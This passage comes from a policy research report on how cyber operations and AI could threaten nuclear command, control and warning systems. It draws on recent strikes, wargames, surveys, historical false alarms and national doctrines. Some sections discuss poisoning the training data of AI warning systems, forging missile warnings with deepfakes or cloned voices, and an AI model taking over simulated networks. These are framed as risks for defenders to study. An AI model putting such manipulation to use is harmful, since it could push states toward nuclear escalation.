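But gunfire also damaged the substations. CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* describes videos of bullet holes, fires and wrecked equipment at three of them, and experts who reviewed the material said this damage could explain the outages by itself. Valentina Aguana, a Venezuelan systems engineer, said power came back within minutes in a few areas and after a couple of hours in others. The faster recoveries would fit a cyberattack, which operators can often reverse, and the slower ones would fit physical damage. Neither she nor the experts found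 evidence of a citywide blackout.

*Layered Ambiguity*, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence institute in London, also discusses the methods separately. Growler aircraft may have jammed the radars, and graphite bombs, which are designed to disable electrical grids, may have cut the power. The grid had been failing for years, and the state of the air defences was uncertain. CSIS's *Imagery from Venezuela Shows a Surgical Strike, Not Shock and Awe* finds that crews had left air defence systems in the open without camouflage. It attributes Venezuela's slow reaction to electronic warfare "and possibly cyber".

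Official confirmation is now a little firmer. General Joshua Rudd, the head of Cyber Command, told senators that his staff had integrated "cyber effects and intelligence" with the mission, but he didn't say what the effects were (Rudd (2026), in *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd*). Mark Montgomery, a retired US rear admiral, told CyberScoop that the planners probably needed months to find cyber targets but only days to prepare the physical ones, even though he considered the Venezuelan grid an easy target.

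### Iran, 2026

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 is a better test because Iran had time to adapt and fight back. Two days after the war began, Nextgov's *How Cyber Command contributed to Operation Epic Fury against Iran* (2026) quoted Caine's claim that space and cyber operations had left Iran "without the ability to see, coordinate or respond effectively".

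The best-described operation helped to kill Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day. According to Financial Times reporting summarised in *The Four Hour Cyber War on Iran* (Uren, 2026), Israel had spent years building access to Tehran's traffic cameras and mobile phone networks, which it used to confirm that Khamenei was meeting officials at his compound. A cyber operation then disrupted nearby phones so that his bodyguards couldn't receive a warning. Of the cases here, this one most resembles a decapitation strike on a nuclear state. The attackers had to hide the danger from one group of people for a short time, and they apparently succeeded.

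About four hours into the attack, Iran shut down the internet nationwide. Uren doubts that hacking was the only reason, since Iran usually does this during unrest, but he thinks the shutdown points to a limit on cyber operations in war. The more damage they do, the more reason the victim has to disconnect, which also cuts off the attacker. A state would find it harder to protect NC3 this way, because disconnecting its command links to get rid of an intruder would itself disrupt command and control.

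Caine's claim was also too strong, because Iran did respond. RFE/RL reports that it fired unprecedented barrages of ballistic missiles. The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, which runs the missile force, had prepared for this around 2009 by giving each of Iran's 31 provinces its own headquarters and chain of command. Foreign minister Abbas Araghchi said on 1 March that military units were isolated and acting on general instructions given in advance. More than a month into the war, the Financial Times' *How Iran keeps firing missiles under bombardment* (2026) quoted a RUSI analyst who thought that missile crews might be using field telephones, messengers or a military fibre-optic network. Iran's air defences had not completely collapsed either. At an April hearing, Senator Jack Reed mentioned a US F-15 shot down over Iran that month (Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony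 on the Posture of United States Special Operations Command* (2026)).

This supports the case for pre-delegation, but it also shows the risk. According to The Soufan Center (2026), Araghchi attributed strikes against Oman to autonomous units that the government couldn't reach directly. The missiles were conventional, so the result was a diplomatic problem, but a nuclear strike of this kind would be the failure that the "never" half of "always and never" is supposed to prevent. Iran also had weeks to keep firing at a lower rate, whereas a state might have only minutes to launch its silo missiles. Few nuclear states would give provincial commanders this much freedom, and China, which delegates late, might not have given such instructions before an attack came.

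### Where AI played a part

No public source documents AI disrupting a control system in any of these operations. AI's best-supported role is in intelligence and planning. Scharre and Depp told War on the Rocks that the Pentagon had used AI to support both in Iran. According to Lawfare, Anthropic's Claude reportedly helped select targets for missile strikes, but selecting targets is different from breaking into a radar network.

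Rudd says that Cyber Command is using AI to improve "exploitation" and "maneuver", military terms that cover getting into networks and moving through them. He also says that many of its pilot projects already have operational impact, but he doesn't connect any of them with Iran or Venezuela. AI may well have helped with the cyberattacks, but for now this is an inference from his general statements.

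Criminal intrusions hint at what AI may change. Uren cites the security company CrowdStrike's finding that intruders now take half an hour on average to move from their first point of entry to another part of the network, down from almost 100 minutes in 2021. He attributes only part of this speedup to AI. The operations described here may understate what an attacker could do now, because they all began before April 2026, when a model first took over one of AISI's simulated networks. AI could shorten the months of preparation that Montgomery describes, though it wouldn't remove the testing problem.

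### North Korea's missile tests

The closest thing to a cyber campaign against a nuclear force is the reported US effort to make North Korean missiles fail. Shortly after North Korea's 2013 nuclear test, General Martin Dempsey, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said the Pentagon would use cyberwarfare, directed energy and electronic attack against North Korean missile launches, according to SC Media. Many launches then failed. Business Insider's *The US has been conducting a secret cyberwar against North Korea's nukes* cites a failure rate of 88 percent for North Korea's attempts with certain Russian-designed missiles, compared with 13 percent when Russians used the same type.

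The comparison is weaker than it looks because Russian engineers knew their own designs, while North Korean engineers were still learning. Suppose that 88 percent means seven failures in eight launches. If each launch had a 13 percent chance of failing, seven or more failures would be almost impossible without sabotage. But if inexperience alone raised that chance to 70 percent, they would happen about a quarter of the time. Nobody outside the programme knows how likely a launch was to fail without sabotage.

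SC Media reports that sceptics of the claim that the United States was sabotaging North Korea's missiles pointed to North Korean incompetence and to three recent successful launches. Jeffrey Lewis (2017), in *Is the United States Really Blowing Up North Korea's Missiles?*, suggests that people turned to rumour and fantasy because the real options for dealing with North Korea were so poor. North Korea successfully tested missiles of intercontinental range later that year, so a sabotage campaign, if there was one, didn't stop the programme.

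Lewis and Unal (2019), in *The Destabilizing Danger of Cyberattacks on Missile Systems* (also published by the World Economic Forum as *Why cyberattacks on missile systems are such a dangerous game*, 2019), are also unsure whether the sabotage worked, but they think such attacks may make a state more likely to use its missiles. They say that President George W. Bush asked the US military and intelligence agencies to infiltrate the supply chain for North Korea's missiles. Such sabotage might make a missile explode without affecting the command system, so even a proven success would be better evidence that sabotage can make weapons fail than that it can stop orders from reaching them.

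### The 2010 fault in Wyoming

In October 2010, crews at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with 50 Minuteman III missiles, then a ninth of the US silo force, for nearly an hour. The Air Force confirmed the incident and traced it to an incorrectly installed circuit card. No hacker was involved, but an attacker would want the same effect, and the outage lasted longer than an intercontinental missile takes to arrive.

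Officials said an airborne crew could still have launched the missiles. The other 400 silo missiles, the submarines and the bombers still had their links. An attacker trying to disable the whole silo force would have had to cut off nine groups of 50 at the same moment and also stop the aircraft from launching the missiles. The incident is worrying because one small part could cut off 50 missiles. If the other groups used the same equipment, an attacker who learned how to cause the fault once might be able to use the same method on all of them.

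### From air defences to nuclear command

The cases vary as much in the quality of the evidence as in the results.

| Case | Effect | Duration and recovery | How well established |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viasat, 2022 | Tens of thousands of modems offline | Hours to weeks; resets and replacements | Technical facts firm, military effect disputed |
| Iranian air defences, 2025 | Fewer or no missiles fired at US aircraft | Not public | Cyber role confirmed, details from anonymous officials |
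| Caracas, 2026 | Power cuts, disrupted radar and radios | Power back in minutes to a few hours | Physical damage clear, cyber's share unknown |
| Iran, 2026 | Disrupted phones, communications and sensors | Cyber advantage lasted a few hours, according to Uren; units fired on advance instructions | Continued firing clear, extent of disruption not |
| North Korean tests | Possible launch failures | Later tests succeeded | Disputed |
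| Wyoming, 2010 | No contact with 50 missiles | Nearly an hour; crews restored contact | Confirmed accident |

An attack on air defences has an easier goal than an attack on NC3. The bombers over Iran needed only a brief gap along one route, and they had stealth and jamming to fall back on if the hacking failed. An attacker trying to stop a nuclear order has to block every channel that could carry it.

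Suppose, for illustration, that a cyberattack has an 80 percent chance of blinding a radar and jamming independently has the same chance. At least one of them will work 96 percent of the time, which many air force planners would accept. Now suppose that the same combination has a 96 percent chance of cutting each of five independent channels for nuclear orders. The chance of cutting all five is 0.96⁵, or about 82 percent, which leaves an 18 percent chance that the order gets through. Combining methods helps the attacker in both cases, but in the second case it could lose several cities if the attack fails.

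The victims were also much weaker than the attacker. Lonergan, who argues that cyber operations seldom escalate, told The Record that she wouldn't use Iran and Venezuela to predict a conflict with China. The public record probably makes cyber operations look more successful than they are, because governments have more reason to announce successes than failures. Senators have received closed briefings on the 2025 Iran raid and the Venezuela operation, so better evidence exists, but outsiders can't check it.

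Still, parts of this record do bear on NC3. The 2025 raid suggests that an attacker can sometimes get around a well-protected system by disrupting something it depends on. NC3 also depends on less protected systems; Stefanovich warns about components, and Hays about commercial satellites. The operation against Khamenei weakens the argument that intruders can't stay hidden for long, since Israel apparently kept its access to Tehran's networks for years. Although traffic cameras and mobile phones are far easier targets than a nuclear command post, leaders and their staff are regularly exposed to them.

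The US military is also getting better at combining cyberattacks with other weapons, which Pimpale considers one of the hardest parts of a disarming strike. The Joint Staff recently set up a cell to build cyber and other non-kinetic operations into its plans from the start. Lieutenant General William Hartman, then acting head of Cyber Command, told senators that the military now treats a cyber capability like a physical one instead of "sprinkling cyber on."

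RUSI expects Russia and China to study the Venezuelan raid closely. They may be no better able than outside analysts to separate the effects of the hacking from those of the jamming and the bombs. Cautious planners in either country would probably assume that the cyberattacks worked, and might then give local commanders more freedom to fire, as Iran did.

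## How leaders act when they doubt their warnings or their control

A government that doubted its own command and control might give local commanders more freedom to fire. It might also hold back because it no longer trusted its weapons to work, or fire early while they still worked. Acton fears that such doubts could push a state towards nuclear use, while Lindsay expects most leaders who calmly weighed the consequences to back down. No leader is publicly known to have faced this choice after a real cyberattack on NC3, so researchers have had other people play the leader's role.

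### A wargame with 580 players

The largest study of this kind is *Hacking Nuclear Stability*. Over two years, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams, at places including Harvard, Stanford, Sandia National Laboratories, Norway, Thailand and Argentina. About 71 percent of the players were American and 73 percent were men. More than half had at least 15 years of professional experience, but only 16 percent called themselves nuclear experts and 15 percent cyber experts.

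Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of "Our State", which faced an equally strong nuclear rival, "Other State". In the first crisis, Other State stirred up an uprising in a border region of Our State, declared the region its own and threatened to defend it by any means, including nuclear weapons. In the second, it invaded, mobilised its nuclear forces and considered using them first. The teams wrote a response plan for each crisis, and the players explained their reasons in surveys.

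The teams differed only in the information in two handouts. Some had an "exploit", a way into Other State's NC3 that would probably stop Other State from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. Some had a "vulnerability", meaning that Other State had the same kind of access to the team's NC3 and it was unclear how to fix the problem. Teams were randomly assigned to have the exploit, the vulnerability, both or neither.

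| Team had | Nuclear alert, first crisis | Used the exploit, first crisis | Used the exploit, second crisis | Used nuclear weapons, second crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 45% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | About 22% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | None supplied | None supplied | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | None supplied | None supplied | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first crisis. In the second, the teams with only a vulnerability did not use them either, and they were the least likely to put their nuclear forces on alert. Almost 90 percent of the teams with an exploit put theirs on alert. If fear of losing control makes leaders strike first, the teams with only a vulnerability should have been the most dangerous.

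The groups are small. If they were about equal in size, six teams with only an exploit and three teams with both used nuclear weapons. That difference could easily be chance. But if having an exploit made no difference, the chance that all nine teams that used nuclear weapons had one would be well under 1 percent.

Most teams with an exploit wanted to use it in a counterforce campaign. In the second crisis, 43 teams wrote plans to attack Other State's nuclear forces or their control, and 39 relied on a cyberattack against its NC3. Nineteen of the 39 combined the cyberattack with other attacks, such as air strikes on the weapons themselves. Pimpale expects a state to use a cyberattack in roughly this way, to gain time for other weapons.

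Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer attribute this behaviour to overconfidence. The teams without an exploit are better evidence of this than the teams that used one, because the handout said the exploit would probably work. In the second crisis, a little over 30 percent of the teams without an exploit wrote one into their plans anyway. Some teams with a vulnerability also planned to repair it, although the handout gave them no way to do so. Many players considered a cyberattack on NC3 one of their less escalatory options because it was covert, but a government that discovered one in its own network might see it as much more escalatory.

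Among players whose team had only a vulnerability, 60 percent in the first crisis and 48 percent in the second thought it had made them more cautious about nuclear weapons. But some simply doubted that the weapons would work, and one wrote of "doubts on [whether] our nuclear deterrence was real." A state with such doubts may avoid starting a nuclear war but also fail to deter one.

Mutual vulnerability also stopped restraining teams when the stakes rose. In the first crisis, teams that were themselves vulnerable used their exploit about half as often as teams that weren't. In the second, higher-stakes crisis, nearly all the vulnerable teams used theirs.

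The game's limits matter for the argument about AI. The exploit was deliberately extreme: it could cut off all nuclear launches, which is unlikely, according to the study, unless a state has a very centralised NC3 with few backups. Nobody played Other State, so no team found out that its exploit had failed or that the enemy had noticed it. The handouts also told players whether their network was compromised, which a real leader would have to guess. The game therefore tested how people act on a known weakness, whereas Acton is mostly worried about suspicion and misreading, so the results are weaker evidence against him than they look.

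### Handing over the decision

Some of the vulnerable teams made another dangerous choice, planning to pre-delegate or automate launch authority. One team told its lower commanders to retaliate for a nuclear attack or a successful attack on NC3, and planned to inform Other State of this. Another wanted to announce that every nuclear site, including the submarines, could retaliate if the country suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war.

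A government that announces such an arrangement warns attackers that blocking orders from the capital may not prevent retaliation. American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan made similar choices when they delegated launch authority in some circumstances, as did the Soviet Union when it built Perimeter.

But the officers then have to decide whether the conditions for firing have been met. In the 2010 Wyoming fault, a badly installed circuit card cut off 50 missiles. Officers with the first team's orders would have had to work out whether a hacker was responsible, and if they had wrongly blamed one, their orders would have been to start a nuclear war.

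An automatic system that launches without an officer's decision can still launch by mistake. Suppose such a system halves the yearly chance that a rival strikes first, from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000. The state is worse off if the system has more than a one in 2,000 chance each year of launching by mistake. No government could show from experience that the risk was lower, because that would take thousands of years of error-free operation.

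A government might also accept these risks because automation could make its threats more believable. Carrying out a nuclear threat against another nuclear state may be suicidal, so the target can reasonably suspect a bluff. A computer wouldn't hold back for that reason unless someone programmed it to. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested whether people respond to this logic.

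Schwartz and Horowitz put a scenario to two samples of the British public and one of members of parliament (MPs). In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030, and Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. In one version, Putin keeps control of the decision to launch. In the other, an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect the NATO attack, and British and American intelligence agencies confirm that the system is on.

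| Sample | Believed nuclear use more likely if automated? | Less willing to cross Putin's red line? | Expected more accidents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | Yes, by 12 percentage points | Yes | Yes, by 13 points |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Yes | No clear difference | Yes |
| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No clear difference, about 39% in both versions | Yes, by 9 points | No clear difference |

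The results from the first sample fit the theory well. The share who strongly opposed crossing the line rose from 10.9 to 20 percent when the threat was automated. For the second sample, Schwartz and Horowitz removed a sentence stressing that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. In that sample, the effect on willingness to fight was no longer clear.

The MPs' responses are harder to explain, because they didn't think the automated threat was more likely to lead to nuclear use, yet about ten fewer of the 117 were willing to defy it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs were less sure of their estimates, since nobody can reason with a computer during a crisis, or that they thought backing down would be easier to justify to the public. The experiment didn't test either explanation.

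An earlier version of the study, *Out of the Loop* (2025), also reports how people reacted to a vaguer Russian warning that didn't mention nuclear weapons. Compared with that warning, an explicit nuclear threat from Putin raised the MPs' opposition to crossing the line by 0.39 points on a seven-point scale. Automating the threat raised it by another 0.18 points, about half as much.

Schwartz and Horowitz's *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (August 2026) says that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down, but only the first sample clearly showed both effects. The article usefully distinguishes such systems by purpose. Perimeter was meant to guarantee retaliation for an attack on the Soviet Union, whereas the system in the Estonian scenario protects a conquest.

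The experiment probably makes automated threats look more effective than they would be, because respondents knew for certain that the system was on. A real government would have to prove that its system was on, perhaps by revealing details that could help a rival hack it. Still, a state that already wanted to automate because it worried that its NC3 was vulnerable might see better bargaining power as an added benefit. The MPs' answers about accidents are worrying because they suggest that politicians may see less danger in automation than the public does.

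### The false alarms of 1979 and 1983

The wargame players knew what was wrong with their networks. During the Cold War, officers sometimes had to find out in minutes.

On 9 November 1979, warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching North America, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* explains that a technician had mistakenly loaded a training tape of a large Soviet attack into a NORAD computer. The system then sent the false warning widely through the US nuclear command network. According to another account by the Union of Concerned Scientists, missile crews went on the highest alert, bomber crews boarded their aircraft, and the president's airborne command post took off without him.

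The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* reports that Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, was about to phone President Carter when he learned that the alarm was false. It gives the apparent cause as routine testing of an overworked computer system.

Several things stopped the alarm from going further. Relations with Moscow were fairly calm, so some officials doubted the warning from the start. The warning centre contacted the radar sites, which had detected no attack, and after six minutes the satellites had not confirmed one either. The false data had entered a computer that processed the warnings, but the sensors were still working, so staff could discover the mistake by asking the sites directly.

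New procedures then kept training tapes off the main system, but they couldn't prevent other kinds of error. National Security Archive documents show that a month before the November alarm, a radar in Oregon had mistaken a space object for a missile launched from a submarine. After three more incidents in May and June 1980, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter that he considered the situation very serious. Marshal Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, complained of "complacency" about false alerts.

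On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported an American nuclear attack. Stanislav Petrov, the key officer on duty, decided it was a computer error and did not pass the warning up the chain of command. Schwartz and Horowitz think that if he had reported it, Soviet leaders could have ordered immediate retaliation. The leaders might instead have asked for more evidence, as the Americans did in 1979.

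Relations were tense when Petrov dismissed the computer's warning, and another officer might well have believed it. The KGB had made detecting Western preparations for a nuclear strike its main objective in 1981, and documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that senior Soviet officials feared a first strike under cover of NATO exercises in autumn 1983.

Soviet leaders also used a computer program, VRYAN, to estimate the risk of an American first strike. Its own users, not hackers, had given it selected information that tended to confirm what Soviet officials already believed about American aggression. According to the US intelligence review that Schwartz and Horowitz cite, this bias contributed to a war scare in 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces in response to a NATO exercise called Able Archer.

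### When someone corrupts the information deliberately

An attacker might use AI to cause similar errors on purpose. The training tape happened to run when relations were calm, but an attacker could time a false alarm for the worst moment and could also interfere with the checks that staff use to detect it.

A forged video of a president announcing an attack could make a false missile track more convincing without touching the warning system, by removing much of the scepticism that helped in 1979. Suppose a sensor reading is 1,000 times more likely during a real attack than without one. If officers think the chance of an attack that day is one in a million, the reading should raise it only to about one in 1,000. If a crisis and a forged speech have already persuaded them that the chance is one in 1,000, the same reading raises it to about 50 percent.

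Shanahan also thinks an adversary could use AI to manipulate internal military communications. This would threaten the old checks more directly, because US staff still confirm warnings in voice calls to the sensor sites. An attacker who controlled the line could use a cloned voice to falsely confirm an attack. Codes and a return call over a separate line would make this much harder.

To fool both the infrared satellites and the radars, an attacker would need to fake an attack whose launch sites, timing and flight paths matched in both sets of data. Corrupting the computer that combines the data may be easier, since one intrusion could make several sources appear to agree. The lesson of the 1979 false alarm is that staff need a way to see the original readings without using that computer.

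An attacker could do harm by making leaders doubt their data, even if no one believes a false warning. Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context*, discuss the "liar's dividend", the advantage an attacker gains when people know that some of their data may be false and start to doubt the rest. They think poisoned data could lead to either paralysis or inadvertent escalation. Paralysis would suit someone about to launch a real attack. The reasoning is similar in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, which ranks attacks on trust in data as the most dangerous kind.

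An attack through poisoned training data, the source of Karasev's "cognitive bomb", works more slowly. The attacker may corrupt the data years before anyone uses the AI system. An air gap around the finished system then gives little protection, because the fault is already inside. VRYAN suggests that such a fault could go unnoticed if the system's mistakes match what officials already believe, since the officials would have little reason to look for it.

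Nuclear warning may be especially exposed to this problem because AI systems have so few real examples to learn from. In *Waltzing into uncertainty*, Zatsepina (2026) points out that many close calls may still be secret, so an AI system could give biased advice without its users realising how much is missing. Developers can fill the gaps with simulated attacks, but then the system learns their assumptions about how a war would start. An attacker could also mislead the system by tampering with the simulation, without access to any real sensor.

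Waiting to see whether any warheads arrive is still the most dependable way to tell whether a missile warning is false, but a state that launches on warning has to decide before then. Communication between rivals could help expose a forgery earlier. Wehsener and colleagues propose hotlines and other measures to make crisis communications more secure and reliable. A leader who sees a video of the other side declaring war could ask them whether it is genuine. The answer may be a lie, but a secure line would at least confirm who gave it.

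### AI inside the warning system

AI could also prevent some of these errors. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026), Agahi describes machine-learning software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks. It uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether the object is likely to be a missile. Other software could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of known missiles, or detect when unusual readings come from a faulty sensor.

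These tools address real causes of false alarms. Better identification of objects might have caught the error in Oregon, and a system that detected a mismatch between the NORAD computer and the sensors could have shown sooner that the warning came from a training tape. In a crisis, reaching certainty a few minutes sooner could determine whether leaders wait or launch.

But the software that removes false tracks is also worth attacking. An adversary who learned how it classified objects might disguise a real missile as something harmless or create a convincing false track. An effective filter could even make a successful forgery more dangerous. Suppose it removes 90 of the 100 false tracks that a station sees each year. Staff would reasonably take the remaining ten more seriously, and would have less practice at doubting them.

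Agahi also distinguishes detecting a launch from deciding whether it is a threat. AI may be good at detection, but judging the threat depends on political and military context that it may lack. A missile test and the first shot of a war could look much the same in infrared satellite data.

Researchers disagree about how far people would trust such a system. Schwartz and Horowitz worry about automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's conclusions without enough scrutiny. A future officer in Petrov's position might trust the machine. But in Wehsener and colleagues' tabletop exercise, players had more confidence in human advice than in advice from AI tools, which they often discounted.

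Distrust could also do harm if it led staff to ignore an AI system that had correctly identified a false alarm. Wehsener and colleagues suggest that people may become less suspicious as they get used to AI. Their exercise predates the major advances in AI of the past few years, so it may already understate how readily officials would accept AI advice.

Officials may not know when they are relying on AI. Shanahan is concerned that AI in ordinary intelligence and surveillance systems could shape what reaches nuclear decision-makers without anyone telling them. Small errors might also build up as one AI system passes its conclusions to another. He wants staff to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning. A president could then ask whether two reports that seem to agree came from the same model.

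Keeping a human in charge of the launch decision doesn't solve this. Several nuclear states have pledged to maintain human control, but their pledges don't specify what information the human sees. Petrov could reject the computer's conclusion partly because he knew it came from a computer. If AI had written the intelligence summary, checked the sensors and estimated the enemy's intentions, he would have had much less independent evidence to check it against.

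### How far to trust games, surveys and old alarms

The type of study affects the answer. In *Evidence of the unthinkable*, a survey suggested that nuclear weapons tailored to particular uses make escalation more likely, but the effect was smaller in a wargame. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* suggests one possible reason, which is that players understand the scenario better than survey respondents do. When Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer asked basic questions about their scenario, players of an online version of their game gave correct answers 97.5 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for people who read the same scenario in a survey. This is a reason to put more weight on their game than on the British survey samples, though the two studies asked different questions.

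Group discussion may also restrain people in a way that answering a survey alone can't. One player in the cyber game reported that colleagues had "overruled and impeached" the head of state for pushing to use nuclear weapons. Real leaders have advisers too, but an American president doesn't need their permission to order a launch.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports a more reassuring result from crisis games in early 2023, whose players had at least ten years of national security experience. The organisers randomly varied what the players knew about a rival's use of AI, and this had no observable effect on the players' strategy. But hearing that a rival has advanced AI is very different from seeing a missile warning that the rival's AI may have forged.

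The closest evidence on false warnings therefore comes from history, which may make the checks on warnings look more reliable than they are. The alarms of 1979 and 1983 ended safely partly through luck. In 1979 the training tape ran in a calm period, and in 1983 Petrov happened to be on duty. In neither case was an enemy trying to make the warning believable. A better experiment would give experienced teams a mixture of real and forged warnings, with the usual means of checking them, and measure how often they could tell the difference before time ran out.

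## Have nuclear doctrines changed?

Several of the wargame teams that doubted their command and control wanted to delegate or automate the launch decision. If real governments have similar doubts about AI-enabled attacks, their nuclear policies may start to reflect them. Policy has three layers, which can change separately. For example, a government can spend billions on new command links without changing its declared doctrine. Declared doctrine is what a government says in public about when it might use nuclear weapons. Force posture covers the weapons, how ready they are and who can order their use. Spending shows what a government is preparing for, often years before the equipment arrives.

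Much of the relevant doctrine is older than modern AI. When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, the United States, Russia and North Korea had each already published a text that treats an attack on nuclear command and control as a possible reason to use nuclear weapons.

### What governments say about attacks on NC3

| State and text | An attack on NC3 | Does that passage name cyber or AI? | What it commits the state to |
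|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2018 | Could count as an "extreme circumstance" | No | Nothing firm; nuclear use is an option |
| United States, 2022 | Not listed, but probably still covered | No | Nothing firm; nuclear use is an option |
| Russia, 2020 and 2024 | Makes nuclear use possible | No | Nothing firm; the president decides |
| North Korea, 2022 | Triggers a nuclear strike | No | An "automatic" strike |
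| China, since 1964 | No separate provision | No | Never using nuclear weapons first |
| Britain and France | No separate provision | No | Little; both are deliberately vague |

The most explicit American wording is in the Department of Defense's *2018 Nuclear Posture Review* (2018), published under the first Trump administration. It says the United States would consider using nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances", which could include attacks on US or allied nuclear forces, "their command and control, or warning and attack ...". The wording covers any method of attack, so a missile that hits a radar and malware that disables it could both qualify.

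The 2010 review had also used the phrase "extreme circumstances", but the 2018 review added sentences that NTI, a Washington organisation that works on nuclear risks, calls unprecedented. According to *US May Consider Nuclear Response to 'Extreme' Non-Nuclear Attack* (2018), Patrick Shanahan, then deputy defense secretary, called the change a stabilising clarification. John Rood, the under secretary for policy, wouldn't say whether a massive cyberattack could lead to a nuclear response. This vagueness is meant to make attackers cautious, but it may do little to restrain an intelligence agency that breaks into a command network only to gather information, since the agency may not consider its intrusion an attack.

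In a sentence of the 2018 review that bears more directly on AI, the Department of Defense warned that breakthroughs making US nuclear forces or their command and control "highly vulnerable to attack" would "dramatically affect" its force requirements, policy and posture. The US government has therefore publicly predicted how it would react if the more alarming views about AI turned out to be right. No administration has since announced such a breakthrough.

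The Biden administration dropped the list of examples in the Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), but kept "extreme circumstances" and referred to a narrow range of other attacks with "strategic effect". The Federation of American Scientists' *The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review* concludes that this wording still includes non-nuclear attacks, so it probably covered an attack on NC3 too. The administration also considered promising never to use nuclear weapons first, but decided against it because rivals were developing non-nuclear capabilities that could do "strategic-level damage".

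The 2022 review does mention cyber operations elsewhere, in a passage on escalation. The Pentagon expected new capabilities, especially in cyber and space, to make a crisis harder to manage. It promised to favour resilient networks and defences that reduce the advantage of moving first. This concern resembles Acton's and Schneider's, and the Pentagon had accepted it a month before ChatGPT was released.

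The second Trump administration has chosen not to write a posture review. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, explained why at a Strategic Command conference in August 2026. He praised the 2018 work on declaratory policy and said there was "nothing to improve on" in what it said about extreme circumstances (Department of War, *Remarks by Under Secretary of War for Policy Elbridge Colby*, 2026). This suggests that the 2018 list, which includes attacks on NC3, is again the best guide to US policy. If so, the US wording on such attacks is more than eight years old. Officials had at least some opportunity to reconsider it, since Colby spoke four months after an AI model first took over one of AISI's simulated networks.

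Vladimir Putin approved Russia's current nuclear doctrine, the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024), also known in English as the Basic Principles, on 19 November 2024. One of its five conditions for possible nuclear use is enemy action against critical state or military infrastructure whose loss would "disrupt response actions by nuclear forces". Malware or jamming could meet this condition as easily as a bomb. The 2020 version already had a very similar condition, so Russia didn't add it in response to recent advances in AI.

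The 2024 document does not name cyber operations or AI. Its list of ten military risks includes missile defence, hypersonic weapons, drones and large exercises near the border. The omission is a little surprising, since Russian scholars such as Romashkina rank false information among the worst threats to a launch decision. But Russia covers information security in other documents, and the broad wording of the condition on infrastructure may make a specific reference unnecessary.

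Two of the other conditions depend on "reliable data", one about ballistic missiles launched at Russia or its allies and the other about a massive launch of aircraft, drones or other aerial weapons that then cross the Russian border. The document does not specify what makes data reliable. Someone who could make a convincing false attack appear on Russian screens could therefore create apparent grounds for nuclear use without touching the infrastructure that carries launch orders.

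North Korea has the most drastic provision. Under its September 2022 law, if an enemy attack endangers its nuclear command and control, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately" (The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through*). The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* adds that the strike would follow an "operation plan decided in advance", and that this provision was new. "Automatically" could mean that a computer would launch the missiles, or that officers already have orders to launch them without waiting for Kim Jong Un.

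The American and Russian texts leave the decision to a president, but the North Korean law makes a strike mandatory with the word "shall". The law also sets a low threshold, since the command system need only be in danger. If officers in Pyongyang found foreign malware in a command network, they could reasonably ask whether the law applied. Kim may not intend to follow the law so literally, but the clause leaves less room for the delay that Acton thinks defenders need to work out what an intruder is doing.

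China has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 not to use nuclear weapons first under any circumstances. Read literally, this rules out a nuclear response to a cyberattack on Chinese NC3, even a successful one. That is a lot to promise for a state that delegates launch authority only late in a crisis. The promise also leaves open what China would do if it interpreted a cyberattack as the first stage of a nuclear strike. The US Department of Defense noted in 2018 that China's declared policy had not changed, but wrote in 2022 that China's growing arsenal might give it the option of limited first use.

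Britain and France have published nothing so specific about NC3. In its 2021 defence review, Britain promised not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states that comply with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but reserved the right to reconsider if "emerging technologies" came to have an effect comparable to weapons of mass destruction. AI could presumably qualify, though the government didn't say so. France says it might use nuclear weapons to defend its vital interests and keeps the definition of those interests vague.

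### What Russia changed in 2024

Russia's 2024 revision is the clearest recent change to a major power's declared doctrine. Harvard's Belfer Center compares it with the 2020 version, in which Russia reserved the right to use nuclear weapons against a conventional attack that put "the very existence of the state" in jeopardy. The 2024 version requires only a "critical threat" to Russia's sovereignty or territorial integrity, and it extends the same protection to Belarus.

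Russia's revised doctrine lowers the threshold for nuclear use, but the change concerns conventional weapons, and neither explanation cited here involves hacking. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine* reports that Moscow had warned Washington that a change in U.S. support for Ukraine would change the nature of the conflict. *Russia Changes Its Nuclear Doctrine*, from the Polish Institute of International Affairs, argues that the revision also reflects the weakening of Russia's conventional forces.

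### More warheads and different options

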